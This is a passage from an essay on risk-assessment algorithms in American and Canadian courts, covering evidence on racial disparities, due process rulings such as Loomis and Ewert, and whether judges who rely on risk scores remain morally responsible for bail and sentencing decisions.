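The Dane County trial would still probably have missed a three- or four-percentage-point increase in the gap between Black and white defendants. Measuring a change in that gap means comparing four groups instead of two, which makes the margin of error at least twice the two and a half points for arrest rates overall. The trial also covered only one county, so it couldn't detect the kind of disparity that arose in Kentucky, where the difference was mostly between courts.

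These studies count against the claim that risk tools generally make racial disparities much worse. They don't rule out a smaller effect, or a large one where judges respond very unevenly to the advice.

### The tool, the data or the judge

The evidence suggests that disparities come more from arrest data and judges' use of the recommendations than from the formulas. In tests of several formulas, Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of arrest or missed court dates. According to ProPublica, a 2016 study of 34,000 federal offenders found higher average scores for Black offenders on the PCRA, the federal supervision tool, but concluded that bias didn't explain the difference. Such tests need to be repeated for each tool and group, which Canada's prison service had failed to do for Indigenous prisoners in *Ewert v. Canada*. The tests also can't detect bias in the arrests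 themselves.

People who would bar all recommendations therefore have a good argument against tools that predict any new arrest, but a weaker one for returning to judges alone. Mayson expects unaided judges to produce more racial disparity than algorithms do, though she admits that the evidence isn't conclusive. She also warns that adding an algorithm to a judge's own prediction will probably compound the disparities of both. This warning is the critics' best argument because most courts combine the two.

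These findings should worry supporters of advisory recommendations more than they usually do, because the gaps in New York and Kentucky arose when judges departed from the tool. At a minimum, courts should publish how often judges override each recommendation, by the defendant's race and housing situation. States should also publish combined totals for all their courts, because in the two-county example each county's figures would look fair on their own.

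Supporters of binding recommendations can fairly claim that requiring judges to release everyone New York's assessment recommends for release would remove most of the racial gap in release on recognizance. The same evidence doesn't support binding recommendations to detain, especially from a tool that predicts arrests. If those were binding, judges would have to jail all 233 harmless people flagged in Group A.

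## Can a defendant challenge the score? Due process in court

If a tool wrongly rates a defendant as high-risk, the defendant needs a way to show the judge the mistake. American courts recognize several rights that should help, but they have mostly read those rights narrowly in disputes over risk scores.

A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information and to see and answer what the judge uses against him. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of information that neither side's lawyers had seen. The information was in a presentence report, the background report that officials prepare for a sentencing judge. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the sentence because Gardner had had no chance to deny or explain the information. Many courts also hold that a sentence must fit the individual.

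These protections are weaker than the ones at trial. The rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing, so prosecutors can use a score without first proving that its method is scientifically sound.

### Loomis and the secret formula

The leading case on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, though the judge could still consider the dismissed shooting charges. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high-risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

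The report also contained a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

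Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores because Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, treats its method of weighing the facts as a trade secret. The court answered that, unlike Gardner, he had seen everything the judge saw. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and he could correct any mistakes.

That answer is incomplete, because if the true number of arrests had been ten, Loomis could have corrected the figure, but neither he nor the judge could have said whether the correction would lower his score. The justices didn't know either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about its tool, but the court refused.

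Loomis also argued that the score denied him an individualized sentence because it describes a group of similar people. The court agreed that a sentence based mainly on COMPAS would raise this problem. But it thought that a judge who weighs the score along with other facts has more information to help her fit the sentence to the defendant.

His remaining claim was that COMPAS counted his gender against him. Loomis thought being male might raise his score, while the state said the software only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown the judge relied on it. He had not brought an equal protection claim, so the ruling doesn't resolve Starr's constitutional objection to such factors. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

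### Can a judge consider a score without its affecting the sentence?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and when setting the terms of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence.

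These rules are hard to follow all at once. Suppose a court has convicted Hale, the invented defendant, of theft, and the judge is choosing between probation and prison. She is allowed to consider his high score when she asks whether he would be safe on probation, but not to use it to decide whether to send him to prison. If the score helps persuade her that he wouldn't be safe on probation, she will send him to prison, and the score will have contributed to that decision.

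Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. But if the other facts leave a judge undecided and the score tips her toward prison, she has treated it as one factor among many, and Hale is in prison because of it. There would be little point in considering a score that could never change a sentence. Scores sometimes tip judges toward jail or away from it, as in the experiment by Skeem and colleagues.

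The judge who sentenced Loomis later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. He may have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But people are not very good at knowing what influenced them, and a judge has an obvious reason to say this when a defendant asks to be resentenced. If the judge had written down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report, the higher court could have compared it with the final one.

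The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and to caution the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
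- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
- the developers meant COMPAS for decisions by corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The justices expected these warnings to help judges give the score its proper weight, but cited no evidence that warnings do this. In Loomis's own case, the prosecutor and the judge both cited the score even though his report already contained a warning, though a single sentencing proves little about judges in general.

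One obvious weakness of the warnings is that they are the same in every file. A judge who reads that studies have raised questions about minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 4. She would learn more from a local figure, such as Montana's own rearrest rate for each PSA score. Wisconsin could test whether its warnings work by asking judges to sentence invented defendants, with the warnings left out of a random half of the files.

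Abrahamson wanted to go further and make judges explain on the record how relevant the tool was and what its strengths and weaknesses were. A judge could learn to recite such an explanation too, but it would at least give an appeals court something to review.

### One tool, two answers

Indiana had already drawn a similar line for the LSI-R, a tool that scores a person on factors including criminal record, work, family life and attitudes. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance. A judge cannot use it to determine the "gross length" of a sentence, but can consider it when deciding how someone serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it. Malenchik got six years with two suspended. If the judge had suspended four years because of a low score, Malenchik would have had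 two years to serve instead of four, and the gross length would still have been six.

The rule in *Malenchik* also prevents defendants from using a low score as a mitigating circumstance. A defendant in a companion case wanted his relatively low LSI-R score to count as one, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010).

Malenchik complained that his lawyer hadn't received the scoring sheets. The Indiana Supreme Court replied that a defendant sees the results in his presentence report and can offer contrary evidence or challenge how staff carried out the assessment. But many LSI-R items depend on a probation officer's opinion, such as whether part of someone's life has "some room for improvement," so a lawyer who sees only the totals can't tell which opinions to dispute.

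The Kansas Court of Appeals took the opposite view of the same tool in *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017). Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the sentencing rules called for probation. Under state law, community corrections could supervise him instead of court staff only if he scored moderate-risk or higher on the LSI-R. He scored high-risk. His lawyer pointed out that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked for the full assessment, but Walls received only the cover page. The trial judge reasoned that the law entitled him only to "diagnostic" reports, and that only medical staff can make a diagnosis.

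The Kansas Court of Appeals threw out the sentence and ordered the trial court to let Walls see the questions, his answers and the score for each. It held that Walls had been denied due process because the law made the judge rely on a score whose accuracy Walls had no chance to challenge. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent. The order also excludes the company's proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. He could therefore find out how the officer scored him, but not necessarily why the tool scores people that way.

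### Iowa asks the defendant for proof

In *State of Iowa v. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking down his ex-girlfriend's door. Prosecutors recommended probation. His presentence report had only one sentence about risk, which stated that a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised indicated supervision at "an intensive level." This was advice on how closely to supervise Guise in the community, but the judge cited it as a reason for rejecting the plea agreement and sentenced him to up to ten years in prison.

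In a companion case, the presentence report recommended a suspended sentence for Sean Gordon. The judge referred to two assessments, one rating his risk as average and the other as high, and sentenced him to up to ten years, according to the Charles City Press. A lower appeals court ruled for both men because no law authorized using the tools at sentencing. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed both rulings without deciding whether using the scores violated due process, because neither man had raised that objection at sentencing. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) reprints a post in which law professor Douglas Berman wrote that the court "dodges" the question.

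Justice Brent Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late, but explained why an earlier objection might not have helped much. Defense lawyers ordinarily get the presentence report only a few days before the hearing. To challenge the tool itself, they would probably need an expert, and a poor defendant needs the court's approval to hire one. That could delay the hearing for weeks, which a defendant hoping for probation would spend in jail. Appel also worried that a score could include arrests that never led to a conviction, which Iowa judges may not hold against a defendant directly. He concluded that a court shouldn't use a score that the defendant has no adequate opportunity to challenge.

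The full Iowa Supreme Court demanded less of the state in *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024). Demetrias Martin was serving 25 years for robbery, and a judge had to set the minimum he must serve at between 50% and 70% of that term, a difference of five years. A new law required the judge to consider a "validated risk assessment." The one-paragraph assessment in his file rated him high-risk for violence. This time the defense lawyer objected, saying he couldn't respond to a bare conclusion without knowing what questions or standards had produced it. The judge said she didn't know what the tool relied on either, gave the assessment minimal weight, and chose 70%.

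The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Martin, holding that a judge may consider a score if the defendant knew about it and presented no evidence of "some actual unsoundness." The justices had a point, since Martin's lawyer had had the report for about two months and could have called its author to testify or asked for more time. But evidence that a tool is unsound usually comes from its inputs, weights and test results, which Martin said he lacked. The court did not decide what the state must do to show that an assessment has been validated, because Martin hadn't raised that question in time.

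Iowa courts have since decided other cases on similar grounds. In March 2025, the state's Court of Appeals allowed a judge to use a score that counted Ryan Allen's unemployment before prison, although he now had a prison job (Iowa Judicial Branch (2025)). A month earlier, the same court rejected another defendant's challenge to a risk assessment because he hadn't preserved his objection. Sean Sheets had his sentences vacated that February after arguing that the trial judge had failed to recognize that he had discretion over the risk information, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025). That argument concerned the judge's powers, so Sheets's win doesn't show that a score was wrong.

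### Canada asks the government instead

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken a law requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders accurate. The service had known of the concern for years and could have done the research, but it kept using the tools.

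Ewert won this point without proving that the tools were wrong about him or anyone else. He would probably have lost under Iowa's rule in *Martin*, because he had no evidence that the tools were actually unsound. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected his constitutional claims because nothing in the record showed that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Two justices would have ruled against him entirely, since they read the law as covering facts such as someone's age and record, not the validity of a test.

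His victory was slow and limited. The Yellowhead Institute (2018), an Indigenous-led research center, notes that the ruling came almost two decades after his first complaint, and that the prison service never finished research it had promised in 2005. The court only declared that the service had broken the law. According to a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), he would still have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision about him.

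The Canadian approach is fairer for questions about the tool as a whole, because a prison service or court system has the records needed to test the tool and a prisoner doesn't. A court can reasonably ask a defendant for evidence about his own arrests and missed hearings, but not for a validation study.

### What disclosure would reveal

With a published point scale, a defense lawyer can find a mistake and show how it changed the score. Suppose last year's missed hearing in Hale's PSA report belongs to another man of the same name. Removing it takes two points off his total for missing court and one off his total for new arrests, and both scaled scores drop from 5 to 4. His lawyer can work this out by hand during the hearing. But the published formula doesn't show whether people who score a 4 in this county behave as the original data predict.

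When a formula is proprietary, the defendant's lawyer can correct the facts but can't calculate how the corrections change the score. Companies argue that if they had to publish their formulas, competitors would copy them and nobody would pay to develop new ones. A court could meet most of that concern by letting a defense expert inspect the formula under an order not to share it. It could also require the company to rescore anyone whose facts were wrong and to report how much each answer contributed to the score. The PSA's developers published their formula, so a tool can be developed without secrecy, though a foundation paid for that one.

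Secrecy is less of an obstacle to testing a score's accuracy across many people. ProPublica measured the error rates of COMPAS without access to its formula. A state that has the scores and arrest records can do the same, so trade secrecy is not a good reason for lacking a local study.

Full disclosure of a language model would do little to help a defendant. Its weights are billions of numbers, and no lawyer could tell from them why it proposed 18 months for Hale. The reasons it writes may not be what led to its answer. Hale's lawyer would need the exact version of the model, its settings, the instructions staff gave it and every document it read. She would also need to rerun the case with one fact changed. Companies often replace their models, so the court would have to keep the old version available until the appeal is over.

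### Is a judge's intuition any easier to challenge?

Defenders of risk tools reply that these demands hold a formula to a higher standard than a judge. A judge who finds a defendant menacing doesn't publish her inputs, weights or error rate, and no lawyer can cross-examine her. Appel accepted much of this argument, writing that undisciplined intuition can end up "telling us more about the judge than the person being sentenced."

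A judge's intuition is opaque too, so it is inconsistent to reject a score for being opaque but trust a hunch. That doesn't justify keeping a formula secret, though. One of the best arguments for a formula is that people can inspect it, and a court that accepts a secret one gives up that advantage. The judge also still uses intuition after seeing the score, so the defendant has to answer both.

A badly chosen weight in a formula affects every defendant in the state, while a judge's odd prejudice affects only her own cases. But one successful challenge to that weight could correct thousands of scores, and judges' prejudices can't be corrected in a comparable way.

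### A right that defendants could use

A workable right to contest a score would separate mistakes about the person from defects in the tool. To find mistakes about the person, the defense needs to see every input, the record it came from, and its weight. Staff should be able to correct an error and print a new score the same day. Quick correction matters most at bail hearings, where there is little time. D'Andrea and Christian ask whether it is even feasible to disclose how an algorithm works at that stage. It is feasible if the tool is a one-page points worksheet, provided that the defendant has a lawyer to read it. The federal law upheld in *Salerno* let defendants cross-examine witnesses, and a worksheet is the nearest equivalent for a score.

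To show that the tool is defective, a defendant needs local error rates, including how many people with each score later missed court or were arrested, and how often the tool wrongly flags people in different groups. Small counties will struggle to supply these rates. If a county has released only 40 people with the top score and police rearrested 14 of them, the rearrest rate is 35%, but the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Such counties would have to pool their records with similar neighboring counties and tell judges how uncertain the result is.

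The defense also needs money for an expert, but not in every case. If a thorough review cost $10,000 and a court sentenced 2,000 people a year, reviewing the tool separately for each person would cost $20 million, while a single review would cost $5 per person. The public defender could bring one challenge on behalf of everyone, perhaps each time the state updates the tool, and the state would have to show that the tool works locally. Individual hearings could then deal with the facts of each case, which would avoid most of the delay that worried Appel.

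Defendants also need a remedy. Loomis lost partly because his judge said the score had made no difference, and almost any judge could say the same. If a score turns out to be seriously wrong, a court could order a new sentencing before a different judge who never sees it, unless the first judge had recorded the same sentence before seeing the score.

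## Does a deciding judge remain morally responsible?

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. His statement helped the sentence survive appeal, but it doesn't settle whether he alone was responsible for it or shared responsibility with the people who built the score. Laws that let a tool advise and a judge decide are mostly based on the assumption that the judge is responsible for the result. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds the same assumption across American AI policy, where keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard.

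### What responsibility requires

Suppose a judge jails Hale, the invented defendant with two missed hearings and an open drug charge, because a tool recommended it. Suppose also that he would have come to court and harmed nobody. It is fair to hold her responsible only if she had control over the decision and knew what she was doing. For a judge with a risk tool, that comes to four conditions:

- She had the power to decide otherwise, in practice as well as on paper.
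- She understood what the score meant and what it left out.
- She had reasons of her own for the decision.
- She had to answer for the result, and knew it.

All of these come in degrees. A judge with thirty minutes for a file has more real power to reject the recommendation than a judge with three, although the law gives them the same authority. A judge's own reasons can include trust in the tool if she has grounds for it, just as a doctor can rely on a blood test she couldn't carry out herself. She doesn't have her own reasons if she follows the recommendation merely because it is printed on the page.

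A judge who meets all four conditions is responsible for jailing Hale, but she may not deserve blame. If the evidence of risk was strong and she weighed it honestly, she owes him an explanation of her decision but doesn't need to apologize for it.

### Nobody to sue

Legal liability is a separate matter, and there is very little of it in this area. A New Jersey court released a man before trial, and a few days later he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son. Rodgers sued the foundation behind the PSA under the state's product liability law, which can make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless.

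In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected Rodgers's claim. Judge Krause wrote the opinion, which held that the PSA is not a "product" because the foundation doesn't distribute it commercially and a formula is neither a physical object nor much like one. Making people pay for harm caused by ideas and recommendations would also raise free speech problems.

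The ruling is not binding precedent and covers only one kind of claim. COMPAS is sold commercially, so part of the court's reasoning wouldn't protect its maker. The lower court had also found that Rodgers hadn't plausibly alleged a close enough link between the PSA and the murder. The appeals court didn't decide that question, which would have required it to consider how much the release was the judge's own act.

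Rodgers could not have won damages from the judge either, because American judges have absolute immunity from damages suits over their judicial decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilized. He had held no hearing, and nobody had told the girl about the request. The usual justification is that judges who feared lawsuits would let the risk to their own savings influence their decisions.

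Few people would conclude that the Indiana judge bore no moral responsibility for the operation. People can also be legally liable without being morally at fault, as when an employer has to pay for an accident that was an employee's fault. So we can learn almost nothing about who is to blame for a wrong bail decision from the fact that nobody can sue over it. But it does mean that the law does less to enforce a judge's moral responsibility than a surgeon's or an engineer's.

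### Machines that nobody can predict

A "responsibility gap" is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because a machine shaped the decision. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. Ordinarily, he explains, a machine's operator is responsible for what it does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual in effect transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do.

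This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and makes an executive wait on the 34th floor for half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale, and the building's owner didn't choose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

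The PSA doesn't create this kind of gap, because its points are fixed and anyone can check them. Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct the stored rules of older, rule-based systems. If Hale's score includes another man's missed hearing, somebody made a mistake that somebody else could have found. The judge can't see the weights in COMPAS, but its maker knows them.

A language model that proposes 18 months for Hale fits Matthias's worry much better, since nobody can say exactly why it didn't propose 12. But his argument depends on having no acceptable alternative to the machine, and courts have one, because judges chose sentences for centuries without language models. If a court buys a system it can't check, the officials who signed the contract can answer for that choice.

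Matthias also considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. He writes that having an expert check each diagnosis would solve the problem, but the program exists precisely because there is no expert to do so. A court always has an expert, the judge, and if the judge really does check the proposal, there is no responsibility gap. But Matthias also thinks people can't supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. A judge who has five minutes and a model's summary of a 600-page file is in roughly that position.

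### Being in the loop is not enough

The most useful account for courts comes from a debate about weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what it would take for people to remain responsible for weapons that choose their own targets. They argue that having a human present is not enough, since someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on controls very little. They propose two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

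Tracking means that the system, including the people in it, responds to the facts and moral reasons that matter. The test is how it would respond if the facts were different. In one example, a program seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was really detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

If Hale missed last year's hearing because he was in the hospital, the PSA can't take that into account. A court that uses the PSA can still meet the tracking condition, but only if somebody tells the judge about the hospital stay and she would change her decision because of it.

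Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understand what it can do and recognize that others may fairly hold them accountable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone behaved reasonably.

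A county could make the same mistake. Its analyst might know that only 35% of released people with the top score get arrested again, not the 53% in the original PSA figures, but not tell the judge, assuming that she will make up her own mind. The judge would then take full responsibility for her decisions while believing that the figure is 53%.

The tracing condition also makes some excuses look weak. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a judge who has worked in bail court for a year without asking what a risk score of 5 means can't excuse a bad decision by saying that she didn't understand the score.

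A judge's duty to check the system has limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. He should find out before takeoff whether it will let him do his job, but he has to trust engineers and inspectors for much of this. If they failed him and he was not at fault, they are responsible.

This account is awkward for people who think the judge must have the last word, because the reasons a system tracks may be those of legislators or designers rather than those of the person operating it. Kentucky's automatic release of some low-level defendants could therefore be under meaningful human control even though no judge sees the cases, while a courtroom in which a judge signs every recommendation might not be.

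### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who operate automated systems can end up taking the blame for a failure to protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, and the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had earlier ignored a filter that kept clogging. Newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make it worse, but they were working with wrong information from a control room that other people had designed.

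Elish expects this to happen most often right after a highly publicized accident, when the operator knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. A killing by a man on pretrial release often attracts that kind of publicity. A county that prints "the judge makes the final decision" on every assessment already has a statement it can cite to hold the judge responsible.

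But judges differ greatly from plant operators, because they can reject a recommendation without asking anyone and are immune from lawsuits. Kentucky's pretrial staff must release defendants who qualify under the state's protocol. If reporters blamed one of them for a release that the rules required, that person would fit Elish's description better than a judge does. A judge is in a similar position only to the extent that her caseload or missing information keeps her from deciding otherwise.

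Ben Green worries more about what human oversight lets officials do than about whether it is unfair to the overseer. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and concluded from the evidence that people are unable to do the job these policies give them. The policies therefore legitimize tools that officials might otherwise have had to defend. An agency can answer complaints that a tool is unreliable by saying that a human checks every result, and it can blame that human if a result is bad.

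Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article Green co-wrote that warns against presenting even meaningful human involvement as a cure for the harm algorithms do. Green would require agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong for bail judges as a group. In Dane County, the judge did better than the PSA's recommendations would have alone, and about a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city Angelova studied improved on their tool. But Green's argument can hold even if some judges succeed. If most overrides make decisions worse, a legislature can't assume that a judge's approval corrects a bad tool's errors, and it should ask for evidence from its own courts.

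### Why handing over the choice is tempting

A bail judge sometimes has to either jail a man who is probably harmless or release him and risk that he badly hurts somebody. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, considers such choices and argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice, each with advantages. People can deceive themselves into thinking it isn't tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the psychological burden. Delegating the choice to another person only shifts that burden, but delegating it to a machine reduces it, because a machine has no conscience. People get that benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible afterward.

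The argument has some force. A judge who lies awake over every release may become too afraid to release anyone, and people then go to jail because of her distress. But relieving the judge in this way would harm Hale. If nobody decided to jail him, nobody can explain the decision to him, reconsider it or admit that it was a mistake, and he has nobody to resent. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that how much reactions like resentment matter is one of the main issues still dividing philosophers who write about responsibility gaps, and that the dispute is much older than the technology.

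An advisory tool doesn't fit Danaher's proposal very well, because he asks people to hand over the choice openly and accept the responsibility gap. A judge who signs whatever the tool recommends, but tells the defendant that she has considered all the circumstances, has handed over the choice and is deceiving someone, perhaps herself, about having done so.

### What judges do with the score

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in the United States, or 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. People who worked in these courts estimated that hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and the most common estimate was five minutes.

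One judge said that staff hand over the reports just as they call the case. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that when he sees a high score, he looks for the reason behind it and asks himself whether he agrees. But he said that when he is in a hurry, he goes straight to the number because "I don't have time to go through all the file." So a judge who meets the conditions for responsibility when he has time may fail to meet some of them when he is busy.

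Many of the judges used the score to defend their decisions. Judge Hall admitted that when a victim wants someone locked up, "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for doing something else. Most of the hearings that Esthappan watched opened with the judge announcing that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When the score didn't support a decision, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it and add a few routine words about the case.

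Judge Garcia had told Esthappan that she worried about high-capacity gun magazines, which were not part of the score. Months later, Esthappan watched her rule on six cases within thirty minutes, using a standard script. The seventh defendant faced a charge involving such a magazine, and his lawyer was arguing for release based on his low score. Garcia plainly made her own decision, right or wrong, when she interrupted to order detention and said that the charge outweighed the score.

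Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores only when it helps them, mostly to make harsh decisions look legitimate. The interviews can't show how often this changes an outcome, and Hall's example is about resisting pressure to be harsh. Still, the interviews suggest that many of these judges are more in control than critics fear. A judge who decides what she wants and then checks whether the score supports it hasn't deferred to the score, but she fails to answer for her decision because the reason she gives in public isn't her actual reason.

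Some judges may follow risk scores they don't believe in. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16% often decided in line with a tool whose scores they didn't often agree with. They may have reached the same result for their own reasons, or they may have found it safer to follow the recommendation.

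There is better evidence on whether judges follow algorithms because it is safer for them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges who were running again became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward.

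A good reason to jail Hale in October would still be a good reason in December. If judges had been taking more care while voters were watching, missed hearings and new arrests should have fallen, but Angelova and colleagues found little change. More likely, a recommendation to detain helped protect judges from an opponent's campaign advertisement, which fits Albright's view that advice lowers the blame a judge expects.

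These judges could have decided otherwise, as they showed a few weeks later. They also had to answer to voters, so public accountability doesn't guarantee that a judge will have good reasons, and it can give her bad ones.

### Whom the public blames

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys of about 200 Americans each, which used real defendants from the COMPAS data. In one survey, either an AI program or a human adviser recommended granting or denying bail, and a judge followed the advice. In the other, either the program or a judge decided alone. Participants read eight cases and rated how much they agreed with statements about responsibility, such as whether the adviser should take the blame for the outcome.

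Participants thought humans had more of the authority and skill the task required, and a greater duty to see it done properly. But they blamed humans and AI about equally for bad results, and didn't blame either very much. They agreed most strongly that whoever advised or decided, human or AI, should justify the advice or decision. They also assigned more blame when the defendant got bail than when he didn't, so judges who fear a bad release more than a needless detention seem to be right about how the public assigns blame.

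The participants were younger and more liberal than the country. More importantly, they rated either the adviser or a decision-maker who acted alone, never a judge who had followed advice, so Lima and colleagues' results don't show whether a recommendation reduces the blame a judge gets. Researchers could test this by describing the same disastrous release to all participants, telling half of them that a tool had recommended it, and asking everyone how much they blame the judge.

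Public opinion wouldn't settle who is responsible, in any case. People may blame a program, but it can't regret what happened or compensate anyone.

### One file at nine in the evening

In an invented county, a judge decides bail alone from an online file, as Utah's judges do. She has three hours for 36 files, or five minutes each. Hale's file contains the theft charge, a paragraph by the officer who arrested him, his record, and a page with his two PSA scores of 5. In this county, two 5s produce a recommendation to detain. Hale was in the hospital during last year's hearing, but the file doesn't include this. The judge orders detention, citing his missed hearings and the open drug charge.

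The judge had the legal power to release Hale. Her practical power to decide well depends on what else she could have done. If she could have put Hale on the next morning's list with a lawyer, she had a good option and didn't use it. If the county's rules forced her to choose between detention and release that night, she had much less control. She could also have spent fifteen minutes on Hale, but only by taking ten from other defendants.

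The judge may well not understand the score. She could easily misread "5 out of 6" as a chance of about 83%, when in Montana it meant 33%. If her county offered training on this and she skipped it, the mistake is her fault, for the same reason a drunk driver's crash is his. If the county never worked out its local rates, it is mostly at fault.

The reasons in the judge's order don't show much, since the tool had already counted both of them. A better test is whether she would have released Hale if the tool had recommended release and the rest of the file had been the same. If so, the recommendation determined the outcome, not her stated reasons. She might not know whether she would have released him.

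The judge signed the order, so Hale knows whom to complain about. But if another judge reviews the case two weeks later and releases him, she may never hear about the hospital. In that case, she will keep making the same mistake and never have to explain it to him.

This judge signed the order jailing Hale, but she is only partly responsible for it. Nobody can fairly blame her for ignoring an excuse she had no way of knowing about. If she could have ordered a hearing, though, she can be blamed for jailing him without giving him a chance to explain himself. The officials who set up detention without hearings share that blame, and they bear most of it if they left her no choice.

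A defendant's file might have a letter from the hospital on page four. If the judge reads it and detains him anyway, she is fully responsible for the decision. If she never gets to page four because the page with the scores comes first, she has been careless, but so has the presiding judge who gave her 36 files.

### Control without frequent overrides

A judge who overrides the tool every day has the power to disagree with it, but overrides often make decisions worse, as they did for about nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city Angelova studied. If judges had to override the tool frequently to be morally responsible for their decisions, courts would have to accept more needless detention and more missed hearings.

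Control depends on whether a judge would depart from the recommendation if there were good reason to, and good reasons may be rare. Suppose that 3 files out of 100 contain a fact that makes the recommendation clearly wrong. One judge reads every file and departs from the tool in only those three cases. Another departs from it in 25 cases, mostly because the defendant has an out-of-state address, and misses all three. The first judge has the kind of control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, while the second often uses the power to override but uses it badly. A court couldn't tell this from the override rates alone, so it would have to look at which cases each judge changed.

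A judge may also learn from her own record that her overrides usually make things worse. She should then override the tool less often. Relying on it becomes a considered policy that she can defend with evidence, and she remains responsible for adopting that policy and for noticing when a case falls outside it.

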